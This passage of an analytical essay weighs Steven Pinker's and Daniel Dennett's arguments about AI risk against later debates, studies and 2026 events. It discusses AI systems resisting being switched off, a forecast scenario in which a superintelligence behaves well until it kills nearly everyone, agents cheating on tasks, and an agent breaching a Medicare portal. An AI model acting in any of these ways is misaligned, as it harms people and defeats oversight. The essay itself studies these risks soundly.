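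Pinker accepts that machines can think. In the copy of the essay on his website, he calls AI an "existence proof" that knowledge, reason and purpose need no soul or special living tissue. He describes knowledge as physical patterns that correspond to facts, reasoning as a process that transforms those patterns, and purpose as feedback in Wiener's sense. He therefore doesn't dispute Tegmark's physics. But he treats reasoning and purpose as separate mechanisms, and much of his argument depends on that separation.

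### Free speech and the telescreen

Pinker uses "tech prophecy" to mean warnings that a technology will bring catastrophe on the society that adopts it. As a graduate student in 1976, he heard one from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who told the class not to work on speech recognition because its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Pinker argues that differences in norms and institutions, rather than in technology, explain almost all the variation in freedom of thought.

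Pinker uses history to argue that technology is not the main cause of repression, since Western countries have not become steadily less free as it advanced. The Inquisition held its autos-da-fé when people wrote with quills, Britain jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell for his pacifism in the age of the wireless, and hundreds of liberal American writers and scholars lost work in the 1950s, when a computer filled a room. He also points out that the countries with the most advanced technology consistently score highest for democracy and human rights, while many technologically backward dictatorships routinely imprison their critics.

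Pinker's explanation is that dissidents have to reach other people to have any influence, through pamphlets or in cafés, and the network this creates makes them easy to find. Dictators can then punish anyone who fails to denounce a neighbour. Democracies have long had the technology to put a connected camera in every bar and bedroom, but they lack the will and the means to impose this on people used to saying what they like. Pinker adds that the prophets can make things worse. Panic about suitcase nuclear bombs, for instance, pushes governments to collect everyone's phone records to appear to be doing something.

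These comparisons show that advanced technology doesn't produce repression by itself, but not that it has no effect. Rich countries tend to have both good technology and free institutions, so comparing Norway with North Korea can't separate the two. A better test is what a repressive government does once it has the technology. Pinker mentions "hypothetical combinations" of the worst totalitarians with the best technology, but by 2019 China was already using cameras, phone searches and databases to police the Uyghurs of Xinjiang. A government also needs far fewer people to watch its citizens if it has software that can read every message. The East German secret police needed about 90,000 staff, and nearly twice as many informers, to watch 16 million people. Pinker is right that citizens of a democracy should watch its laws first, but his argument offers little to people whose government has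 no such laws.

He then makes five arguments about AI.

### 1. Goals are separate from intelligence

Pinker criticises stories based on the assumption that a more intelligent machine will tame or exterminate people, just as people have done to less intelligent animals. He says this confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence". People want to dominate rivals and collect resources because their brains evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. A machine that didn't evolve this way need not have either goal.

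Pinker defended this view against Stuart Russell in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), a podcast from Tegmark and Tallinn's Future of Life Institute. He traced it to the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and cannot choose our ends. Writers on AI risk call a similar idea the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom defined as the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pinker called the name a "fancy-schmancy" way of referring to Hume.

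The two sides therefore share a premise, from which Pinker concludes that a superintelligence need not be hostile and Bostrom concludes that it need not be friendly. Both conclusions follow, but we can't predict from either how a superintelligence would behave. That depends on where its goals come from, and on whether machines with very different goals would take the same dangerous steps to achieve them.

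Russell thinks intelligent machines would try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Pinker answered that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a honeybee dies when it stings. The phone is a poor example because it makes no plans. The bee is a better one because it shows that evolution can produce an animal that sacrifices itself. But that behavior evolved because the bee's death protects the colony, which carries its genes, whereas being switched off halfway through a task usually does nothing to help a robot complete it.

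Pinker also assumes that a machine's designers choose its goals. His own account of human ambition is a reason to doubt this, because natural selection produced ambition without anyone intending it. Training a neural network is also a selection process, since it keeps whatever improves the score. Most training tasks don't reward dominance, so Pinker may well be right that a drive for it won't appear by itself. But engineers choose only how the network is scored, and they find out afterwards what goals it has learned.

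In the same conversation Pinker suggested that reason can lead towards morality after all. Anyone who needs to persuade others cannot insist that only their own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". This argument may work among people, who depend on one another, but a machine that no longer needed our agreement would have no such reason to be fair.

Russell said he knew of no serious researcher on existential risk who feared a will to power, and called the idea a straw man. Pinker's argument is a good answer to films about rebellious robots, but a much weaker one to Tegmark, who describes a superintelligence that could harm us without malice.

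### 2. Intelligence is a set of skills

Pinker calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each using its own kind of knowledge to solve its own kind of problem. People are equipped to find food, charm partners and bring up children, while computers can recognise faces or simulate the climate. Because the problems differ, he thinks it makes no sense to ask when AI will exceed human intelligence, and he doubts that AGI is a coherent idea.

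Russell replies to this kind of argument in his essay in the same book. If "smarter than humans" means nothing, he argues, then "smarter than gorillas" means nothing either, and gorillas should have nothing to fear from us. In 2020 he made the same point with chimpanzees, which can memorise strings of digits better than people can. We don't beat them at everything on a single scale, but their survival still depends on us. Pinker objected that such comparisons assume the smarter side will compete with the other. His objection is fair as a point about motives, but in making it he concedes that one species can be more capable than another in the ways that matter. People have harmed gorillas mainly by clearing forest for farms and timber, which doesn't require any desire to dominate them.

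Russell also described how a machine might get from board games to the real world. A Go program sees the whole board, knows all the rules and chooses among a few hundred moves, in a game that lasts a few hundred turns. A person sees only part of the world and has to learn its rules. Russell estimated that we have 600 muscles and can move each about ten times a second, or nearly two trillion possible movements over a ten-year plan. Researchers try to remove the game's restrictions one at a time without making the machine's decisions worse. If they succeed, a general fighting such a machine will be as helpless as a human Go player, because the machine will have anticipated every plan. Russell called this conceivable but "not necessarily" plausible. The argument requires only methods that work on many kinds of problem, not a single quantity called intelligence.

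Pinker had made the same argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to it that year in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*. Aaronson accepted that minds contain special-purpose modules but thought they plainly also have a general ability to solve problems. Isaac Newton had more of this ability than most people, and most people have more of it than a chicken. Newton's brain was nowhere near the limits set by physics. If a brain that small could change the world so much, Aaronson could not see why removing its limits would be like building a slightly better clock.

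Pinker has also argued that nobody needs a general machine, because specialised ones are more efficient. In Walker's podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he asked whether anyone really hoped that ChatGPT would learn to drive. The physicist David Deutsch replied that his washing machine would once have had a circuit that could only run washing machines, but general-purpose chips became so cheap that manufacturers now program one of those instead. Similarly, companies that used to build one program to translate and another to summarise can now use the same language model for both.

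Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, pressed this point in October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He cites studies that found a general factor of ability in rats and across species of primates and birds. He finds something similar in AI, where the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without special training in each. This shows that the models' skills have been rising together, which we had no reason to expect from Pinker's picture of separate gadgets. It doesn't prove that they have one underlying faculty, because the newer models also had more training of every kind.

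Another part of Pinker's argument has held up better. He accuses the prophets of confusing AGI with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and speed of every particle and can calculate the future. A real machine has to learn about the world by testing ideas against it, and faster thinking doesn't speed up the tests. Pinker told Deutsch that doctors, for example, can learn whether a treatment works only as quickly as they can run clinical trials. Deutsch agreed, and said that the need for experiments makes runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of the story. This is a good argument against a machine becoming all-powerful overnight, but a weaker one against it happening over ten years.

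### 3. The systems of 2019 were narrow

Pinker thought that the public was taking the latest AI hype too seriously. He wrote that no existing program had tried to enslave its programmers, and that each was good only at a narrow task. The programs worked only where inputs and outputs were well defined, training examples were plentiful, success was easy to measure and the environment didn't change. They failed at anything that required "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning".

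This was a fair description of AI in 2019, and Russell agreed with most of it a year later. He said deep learning systems don't really know things and can't read a book and then use it to design a radio telescope. Pinker replied that in some ways the field had "already hit the wall". Someone who asked a voice assistant for music players without a camera would get a list of music players with discussions of their cameras.

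Pinker repeated the judgement as the models improved. Alexander recalls that in 2022 they disputed whether larger models would learn to add one trophy to two, which GPT-3 had failed to do. Alexander expected they would, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that a chatbot couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models easily do both the addition and the inference about the afternoon.

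By 2026 the description no longer fits, because AI has produced results that require long chains of abstract reasoning. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026), describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that October, and how a computer checked the proof. The hypothesis was a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve a basic logic problem. GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture that December, and had proved the main result in the proof-checking language Lean. The conjecture was a major open problem about the shapes of spaces.

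Mathematics is also where Pinker's point about experiments matters least. A mathematician can test an idea without waiting for patients to recover, and a proof checker such as Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. Success there is weaker evidence that AI will soon master medicine or war, where testing an idea means waiting for events in the world. Nor does it resolve Pinker's more recent complaint that language models invent things, since no program can check a legal brief the way Lean checks a proof. In Marriott's *Steven Pinker* (2025), an interview in the *Times*, Pinker called this tendency to invent "built into the architecture" and doubted the wilder predictions about office work.

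Alexander's examples damage Pinker's record as a forecaster and weaken his claim that general intelligence is incoherent. But they don't affect his argument about goals, because a machine can prove theorems without having any goal beyond the proof.

### 4. An AI needs human help

Even a machine that did want power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without people to help it, Pinker writes. To improve itself, it would need faster chips, a power supply and robots to act for it, all of which its victims would have to work to provide. His advice about the imagined computer that is malevolent, all-powerful and impossible to switch off is not to build one.

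Aaronson responded by imagining a mammoth that watches the first humans arrive. The mammoth might reason that the humans are clever, but that it is bigger and stronger and cleverness alone cannot produce spears, and for a while it would be right. He estimated that the human catastrophe for wild animals took between ten thousand and a million years. On whether people would avoid building dangerous things, he pointed out that they built nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed excellent at the time. A dangerous AI would be harder to contain than a bomb because people can copy its code.

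Walker raised a related objection, that the danger comes from the most careless developer and a race rewards whoever cuts corners. Pinker replied that sophisticated systems take large numbers of people to build, so they fall under the ordinary constraints of companies and institutions. He said a teenager in a basement would not outdo every technology company and government together. This is true of training the largest models, but a finished model is a file that others can copy, and a large company in a race can also be careless.

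Customers now pay to hand over control to AI, which Pinker imagined would take people a lot of labour and seemed to assume nobody would do willingly. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts a user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026). An agent with an email address and a means of payment can get people to do things for it, even if they don't know what they are helping with.

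AI agents have also broken into systems without permission. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, discusses how an OpenAI agent breached an online portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme. Korman considers this a mundane danger and thinks AI companies' fixation on a future "machine god" makes it worse. That conclusion is close to Pinker's, but the incident counts against his premise, because an agent that can break into a system doesn't need the cooperation of the system's owners.

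In the physical world, people still run the power stations and chip factories, so an AI that killed them in 2026 would soon lose its electricity. Pinker's argument therefore still holds against a sudden takeover this year. But the scenarios that worry people most allow for this dependence on humans. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with an example from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligence cures most diseases, ends poverty, and waits until people believe it is safe. It covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, and in 2030, once people are in its way, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. This may be far-fetched, but in this scenario people willingly help the machine for years.

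### 5. The misunderstood wish refutes itself

The remaining fear, which Russell inherited from Wiener, is that a machine will carry out a badly worded goal literally. In two of Pinker's examples, an AI told to control the water level behind a dam floods a town, and one told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but cannot understand a simple request. He argues that intelligence is the ability to balance conflicting goals and grasp what a speaker means, so an engineer could not build an intelligent machine and forget to include that ability.

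Aaronson noticed that Pinker's claim that an intelligent machine would never pursue a foolish goal conflicts with the rest of his case. If intelligence is a set of tools that can serve any goal, as Pinker argues, a very intelligent machine could pursue one that looks insane to us.

The conflict comes from assuming that a machine that understands what a person wants will also be moved by it. A machine can understand without being moved, as a con man understands his victim. Pinker himself is an example. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he explained that evolution gave people desires that tend to produce children, and wrote that he had chosen to have none and that if his genes didn't like it, they could go jump in the lake. He understood what his desires had evolved to do, but this gave him no reason to do it.

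Pinker could answer that a machine that aims to do what people mean will use its understanding to do it well. That is true, but it assumes that somebody has already solved the value alignment problem, which is how to give a machine that aim. Events since 2019 support half of his argument. Language models became good at interpreting ordinary requests as they became more capable. But understanding a task hasn't ensured obedience, since some AI agents still cheat on tasks whose purpose they can describe correctly.

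In 2020 Pinker put more weight on the point that a machine would have more than one goal. Even a car, he said, has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine, and a machine that pursued a single goal at any cost would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell called this a red herring, because any set of goals adds up to one ranking of possible futures. For example, a taxi program might try to save both time and money, counting each minute as a dollar. A 20-minute trip that costs $30 then totals $50, and a 25-minute trip that costs $22 totals $47, so the program picks the slower one. Its two goals produce a single ranking, which ignores whether the slower route passes a school and would still leave out something else if the school were added.

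Russell's own example was the colour of the sky. Nobody would put it on a list of human values because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Russell suggested that if Pinker thought the list was easy to write, he should publish it in his next paper. Pinker didn't, and answered that no one was going to build such a machine and that developers should build tools for specific problems instead. That was a reasonable hope in 2020, but companies have since built general agents because customers want them.

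### What testing can do

Pinker bases his trust in engineers on the accident statistics of rich countries and on the view that safety is part of good design. He told Walker that a bicycle tyre that doesn't blow out is simply a bicycle tyre. He also quoted Russell's similar remark that nobody talks about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. Pinker concludes that every AI researcher should be a safety researcher.

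Russell doubted that testing could show that an AI was safe. Intel tried billions of calculations on its Pentium chip in the 1990s and still missed a fault, which Russell remembered as being in multiplication but was in division. The fault is usually estimated to have affected one random division in nine billion, so someone who tested nine billion random divisions would have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A test of a powerful AI would have to cover everything it might do in the world, and the machine in "AI 2027" also behaves well for as long as that suits it.

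Pinker reasonably replied that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee every way an AI could fail, it is also too complicated for the AI to foresee everything people will do to stop it. An AI whose plans always work, like the one in these scenarios, probably cannot exist. But a fallible AI could still be dangerous. It would only have to be better at such plans than its opponents, and its failures might also do great harm.

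Evidence from 2026 supports Pinker's conclusion better than it supports his reasons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that as of July the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a rise in the risk. Pinker can point out that a company published an assessment and allowed outsiders to criticise it, much as his culture of safety requires. But he argues in his essay that technology becomes safe because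 engineers make it so, whereas METR thought these models were safe mostly because they were weak, which will cease to protect us as models improve.

### Is it worth worrying about?

Pinker and Russell were closer in 2020 than their argument suggests. Russell didn't think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because he expected early warnings followed by strong restrictions. They disagreed about whether it helps to describe the disasters. Russell thought a culture of safety consists of people who say that a certain design will explode. He compared refusing to discuss failures to the conduct of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting nothing was wrong. Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers, but he didn't think stories about human extinction were part of ordinary engineering.

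Russell and Pinker both used nuclear power as a warning. Russell said the industry collapsed after Chernobyl because it had paid too little attention to risk, so the world lost its benefits. Pinker said exaggerated fear made countries give up a technology that would have slowed climate change. Pinker is probably right that the reaction did more harm than the accident, though Russell is also right that there would have been less of a reaction without the accident.

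Pinker also objects to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities. If human extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, then even a minute chance of it seems to justify any expense. By that reasoning, he said, we should prepare for the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, people could fairly ask whether it was a good idea. Pinker's objection is sound against anyone who argues from tiny probabilities, but it doesn't apply to Tallinn, or to Alexander, who has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

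### Pinker in 2026

Pinker has become harsher about such numbers. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes him dismissing them as "moods with decimal points" in his dispute with Alexander. He was milder with Walker, saying that putting a number on one's confidence is a useful discipline and that forecasters who do it outperform newspaper pundits, but that it amounts to picking numbers at random where our ignorance is spectacular. This criticism of Alexander's odds is fair, since nobody has a record of earlier superintelligences to count. But it applies equally to low odds, and to calling the danger preposterous.

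On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, and Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) describes formal debates as "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He praises Alexander's integrity but stands by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which a machine turns our bodies into paper clips. He also repeats that intelligence is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

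Pinker made a broader accusation in 2023, which Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced with some sympathy. He called discussions of the threat "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and the history of technology, and said that they pile one dubious assumption on another. Long chains of assumptions do deserve suspicion, but Pinker's reassurance also depends on one, in which developers choose the right goals, test them properly and keep control of what they have built.

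Someone can reject Pinker's reasons and still think extinction unlikely. Aaronson found many faults in Pinker's arguments, but in a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he wrote that he was still not fully on board with the standard story, in which a misaligned AI sooner or later turns everyone to goo.

The long essay of 23 November continued the dispute with Alexander, and four days later Pinker discussed it in Shermer's podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026). The first question in the episode's description is the one he asked in 2019, whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Robbins, judging the dispute in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, credited Pinker with calling intelligence a mechanism. She also noticed that the two men agree on more than their tone suggests, since both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without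 banning it. They still have reason to want different rules. The safety record Pinker admires came from regulators who studied accidents after they happened, but if Alexander is right about the odds, regulators would have to act before the first accident.

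## Daniel Dennett on building tools and not colleagues

Pinker trusted developers to build tools for specific problems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), who taught at Tufts University, shared that goal but doubted that developers would stick to it without legal pressure. In "What Can We Do?" he describes the AI of 2019 as a collection of powerful tools that people were liable to mistake for colleagues, and he advises against ever building artificial colleagues. *Wired* published an adaptation, *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, on the day the book came out (Dennett, 2019).

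### Vitamin C and lost skills

Dennett starts by comparing people's dependence on their inventions to their need for vitamin C. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but our primate ancestors ate so much fruit that a mutation breaking this process did little harm. Natural selection did not remove it, and their descendants have to get the vitamin from food. "Options become obligatory," Dennett writes, and he thinks credit cards, smartphones and the internet became necessities in a similar way after starting as attractive choices with small drawbacks.

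Dennett returned to this worry in March 2019, when he discussed AI with the philosopher David Chalmers in Brooklyn. In the transcript, Brockman's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019), he calls it "the GPS problem magnified", because people who always use satellite navigation forget how to read a map. He feared that people would become fragile in this way long before anyone built a superintelligence.

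The comparison with vitamin C is too pessimistic for map reading, which anyone can relearn from a book. It fits better for skills such as surgery, which take years of practice under an expert. If one generation leaves such work to machines, the next will have nobody to learn it from.

### Recordings that nobody can trust

Dennett's main example of a hidden drawback is digital recording. It gave people nearly perfect copies with only a slight loss of quality, but it also made it possible for AI to forge recordings of events that never happened. For about 150 years, people had used photographs to settle questions that once depended on memory and trust. Dennett imagines courts going back to film, kept in tamper-proof storage until a jury sees it, but expects that somebody would soon find a way to cast doubt on that too, since a reputation for credibility is much easier to destroy than to protect.

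Conscious Entities' *Consciousness Not Needed* (2019), a blog post about the essay, predicted that the return to film would never happen. It also noted that people used to say the camera cannot lie, and were often proved wrong. But Dennett's point does not require old photographs to have been perfect. Once forgeries are common, anyone caught by a genuine recording can call it a fake. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recorded remarks by Elon Musk were real, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument.

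### What Turing did not foresee

Turing based his test on a parlour game in which a hidden man and woman exchange written messages with a judge, and each tries to convince the judge that he or she is the woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine. In the draft on Epstein Exposed, Dennett argues that Turing tacitly assumed only a conscious, intelligent agent could devise a winning strategy. Turing pictured a player who works out what a woman would say from a theory of how women think. He did not foresee that a program could produce equally convincing answers by finding patterns in a huge amount of human writing, without understanding any of it.

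Dennett still defended the test. He thought a machine able to fool a sufficiently ingenious judge would have to be a conscious agent of some kind. The judge's advantage is the number of things people can say, which Dennett called "Vast", meaning very much more than astronomical. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of twenty words. Even if only one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, 10⁴⁰ would remain, far more than the internet could ever hold. Dennett therefore advised the judge to invent something new instead of looking for a fact that nobody had put online.

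This advice works well against a program that looks up its answers, but less well against one that can apply what it has learned to new material. In 2026, AI settled open mathematical problems with proofs that nobody had written down before. Dennett called the AI of 2019 "parasitic on human intelligence" and was wise to write that it could not "yet" go beyond its data by thinking about its own thinking.

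### A promise from a machine

Dennett used "strong AI" to mean a machine with general intelligence, which he usually assumed would also be conscious. He complained that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum could never decide whether such a machine was impossible or possible but evil. Dennett himself thought it was possible in principle but undesirable. He argued that it must be possible because people are themselves "robots made of robots made of robots", down to the proteins that move things around in cells. In Brooklyn he compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which could be built but would be foolish and far too expensive. He added that the world already has plenty of conscious agents.

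Dennett's main argument against building artificial colleagues comes from asking his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, not for an owner. The difficulty is making a robot that deserves the legal status of a responsible agent, which small children, for example, do not have, rather than getting it to understand the clauses. Dennett thinks robots would fail because, like Superman, they are "too invulnerable to be able to make a credible promise".

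Suppose a builder could gain £10,000 by taking a deposit and disappearing, with a 50 per cent chance that a court would make him pay £50,000. His expected penalty is £25,000, more than he would gain, so he does better to finish the job, and a customer who knows this can rely on him without liking him. Prison would hardly trouble a robot in his place, and dismantling it would not kill it if its software still existed elsewhere. With no penalty that matters to the robot, only the £10,000 would count. Dennett thinks backups would change human morality just as much. Someone with a backup from Friday could dive off a bridge on Saturday for the thrill and be restored on Sunday, with no memory of the dive.

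But companies can't go to prison either, and they can still sign contracts because courts can take their money. A law could require a robot to own something it would lose if it broke its word. Most people also keep promises even when nobody could punish them for breaking them, and a designer might be able to give a machine a similar habit.

Dennett also assumes that a robot would not mind confinement unless someone had built in a desire to wander. Russell's coffee robot suggests otherwise, since a machine with any unfinished task loses something if its owner locks it up. That loss would make punishment effective, but it would also give the machine a reason to disable its off-switch. A robot with enough at stake to make a credible promise would therefore be more dangerous in another way, which is a better reason not to build one than Dennett's.

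### False advertising and licences

Dennett blames Turing for setting AI researchers a challenge to fool people. Ever since, he says, they have hidden the gap between machines and people with "cutesy humanoid touches". The first famous example was Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions, yet people still believed they were having a serious conversation. Dennett wants the public to treat such touches as "false advertising" and condemn them.

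Dennett would also make anyone who encourages too much trust in an AI system morally and legally accountable. People who operate these systems for serious decisions would need a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do, and a bond, money they forfeit if they do harm. Insurers would then press makers to find the weaknesses in their products and train operators to watch for them. Makers would have to list the questions a system cannot responsibly answer, much as drug advertisements list side effects, and would face heavy penalties for flaws they "overlook".

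To get a licence, an operator would take an inverted Turing test, which tests the judge instead of the machine. The operator, acting as judge, would fail unless he or she could find the system's gaps and weaknesses. Dennett recognizes that this training would be unpleasant. He calls the ability to resist treating an apparent person as a person "an ugly talent", close to racism, and expects that even the best operators would sometimes befriend their tools.

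This scheme would suit a hospital or a bank, where a few trained people use a system to make important decisions. It is hard to apply to a chatbot with a billion users, and the examination would need rewriting with every new model. Liability is more practical for mass products because it falls on a few companies.

### Whether tools can stay tools

In Brooklyn, Chalmers called Dennett's plan "a beautiful vision" but doubted that it was realistic. His example was navigation software, which at first only showed drivers a route, until Tesla added a button that let the car follow the route itself on motorways. Chalmers expected armies and stock traders to go the same way, because waiting for a human decision would put them at a disadvantage. Dennett replied that if market pressure did make autonomous AI inevitable, "we're in for a very bad future indeed", which accepted the objection more than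 it answered it. Dennett had himself predicted that elderly care would be the major market for AI, and that companies would have good commercial reasons to make those machines seem human.

Stuart Russell sent in a question asking whether there was any middle ground between conscious beings and tools, such as a program that pursues goals in the real world as competently as AlphaGo plays Go, but without consciousness. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems need not be conscious in any interesting way. He said human consciousness depends on being able to examine one's own internal states, then examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. Chalmers added that human safety depends on what a system can do, and that if it has goals and the power to achieve them, "that's already enough to get the party going".

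Russell and Chalmers are right that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious. A heat-seeking missile feels nothing, but it still endangers the pilot of the aircraft it follows. Consciousness matters to whether people can wrong a machine, which other essays in the book discuss, but it has little bearing on whether the machine can harm people. Dennett contrasts tools with conscious agents, which leaves out the unconscious agents that Russell and Tegmark fear most. His point about responsibility still applies to these agents, because if a machine can't answer for its actions, somebody else has to. He said in Brooklyn that his real fear was giving machines "more autonomy than they can handle".

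### Counterfeit people

By 2023 Dennett was much more alarmed. That May he published an essay in *The Atlantic* about AI systems that pass for human, which he called "counterfeit people". In the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he calls them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and says that, unlike nuclear bombs, "these weapons can reproduce". He argues that democracy depends on informed consent, and that either counterfeit people will exploit our fears to talk us into policies that leave us open to more manipulation, or we will stop paying attention to anything.

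Dennett wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along, as with counterfeit money. He took the idea from the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that stops many photocopiers from copying them. He proposed that AI companies put a similar watermark in everything their systems produce, that phones and computers warn users when they detect it, and that anyone who removes it face "horrific penalties". Watermarking is more promising for video than for text, because rewording a passage can destroy its watermark. Anyone can also run a freely available model on their own computer without adding a watermark.

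Dennett may have had a personal reason for his alarm. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that the alarm came partly from DigiDan, a project by the philosophers Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel. They and a colleague trained GPT-3 further on Dennett's writings and asked it philosophical questions that he had also answered. Experts on his work then tried to pick his answer from a set of five, the other four of which were the model's. They were right about half the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

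Schliesser (2023), a philosopher who had commented on a draft of the essay, took the danger seriously in *Counterfeit digital persons* but questioned the comparison with counterfeit money. He argued that forgers mostly threatened the ruler's control of taxes and currency, and that countries dropped the death penalty for forgery as power moved to parliaments. He feared that governments might overreact and create a surveillance society to stop machines from passing as people.

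The essay also reopened a question about Dennett's own philosophy. He was famous for the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player does this with a computer when she thinks it wants to trap her queen. Dennett held that if the strategy works well enough on a system, the system really does have beliefs. A commenter on Daily Nous asked what he would say to someone who found it useful to treat counterfeit people as real. Others replied that he had never thought having beliefs was enough to make something a person. This is a good defence of the *Atlantic* essay, but not of the 2019 one, which says that AI systems are not agents at all. If the best way to predict an AI agent today is to ask what it is trying to do and what it knows, then by Dennett's own test it has goals and beliefs.

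Dennett also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, the *Statement on AI Risk*. The organisation verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In 2019 he had dismissed ideas of AIs literally enslaving us as distracting "fantasies", and his publisher had grouped him with the sceptics. By 2023 he evidently no longer thought the subject a distraction, though he could sign the statement and still worry more about counterfeit people than about superintelligence, because it does not specify how AI might cause extinction.

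Dennett died in April 2024. The following year, Tufts held a symposium on artificial consciousness in his honour. *Can AI Be Conscious?* (Tufts Now, 2025) reports that most of the experts there thought conscious AI would not be a good thing.

### Machines that pass the Turing test

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying a machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the pass mark. His criterion was whether the judge would be wrong as often with a machine as with the man in the original game.

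In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had participants talk for five minutes with either a human or a program. The participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent. GPT-4 therefore beat Turing's forecast, but it was judged human less often than real people were.

In 2025 the same researchers used a harder design, closer to Turing's own. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that 284 participants played eight rounds each. In every round an interrogator talked to a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then decided which was the person. A program indistinguishable from people would therefore be chosen half the time. GPT-4.5 was chosen in 73 per cent of its rounds when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's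 Llama 3.1 was chosen in 56 per cent with the same instructions, which is not significantly different from half. UC San Diego Today's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* says this was the first time anyone had found that models were judged human as often as people in Turing's format.

The other results support much of what Dennett wrote about the test. Without the instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of its rounds, although the model was the same. GPT-4o, also without a character, won 21 per cent, slightly less than ELIZA's 23 per cent. Since ELIZA did not understand more than GPT-4o, the judges were responding largely to manner. Most judges made small talk, but those who followed something like Dennett's advice, by saying something strange or trying to make the program ignore its instructions, did better.

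Machines were less convincing in speech. In English tests in *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to spoken conversations judged GPT-4o to be human 26 per cent of the time and real speakers to be human 87 per cent of the time. No system in the study reached 40 per cent in English or Chinese.

*Inverse Turing Bench* also tests the judge, as Dennett had proposed, but its judges are language models. They read 557 pairs of conversations from the 2025 experiment and have to say which witness in each pair was human. Dennett's test would require a judge to find out where a system goes wrong, as well as recognise it as a machine.

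### Personal agents and the duty to disclose

Chalmers was right about the incentives. Companies now sell agents such as OpenAI's Dots to the public. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, Meta's rival agent, within a month and a half.

Contract law still treats such agents much as Dennett wanted. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, a program can form a contract that no person has looked at, but the contract binds the person who uses the program. The official commentary calls the program a tool of that person. An agent can therefore buy a plane ticket, but it can't promise anything on its own behalf, and the person using it has to pay.

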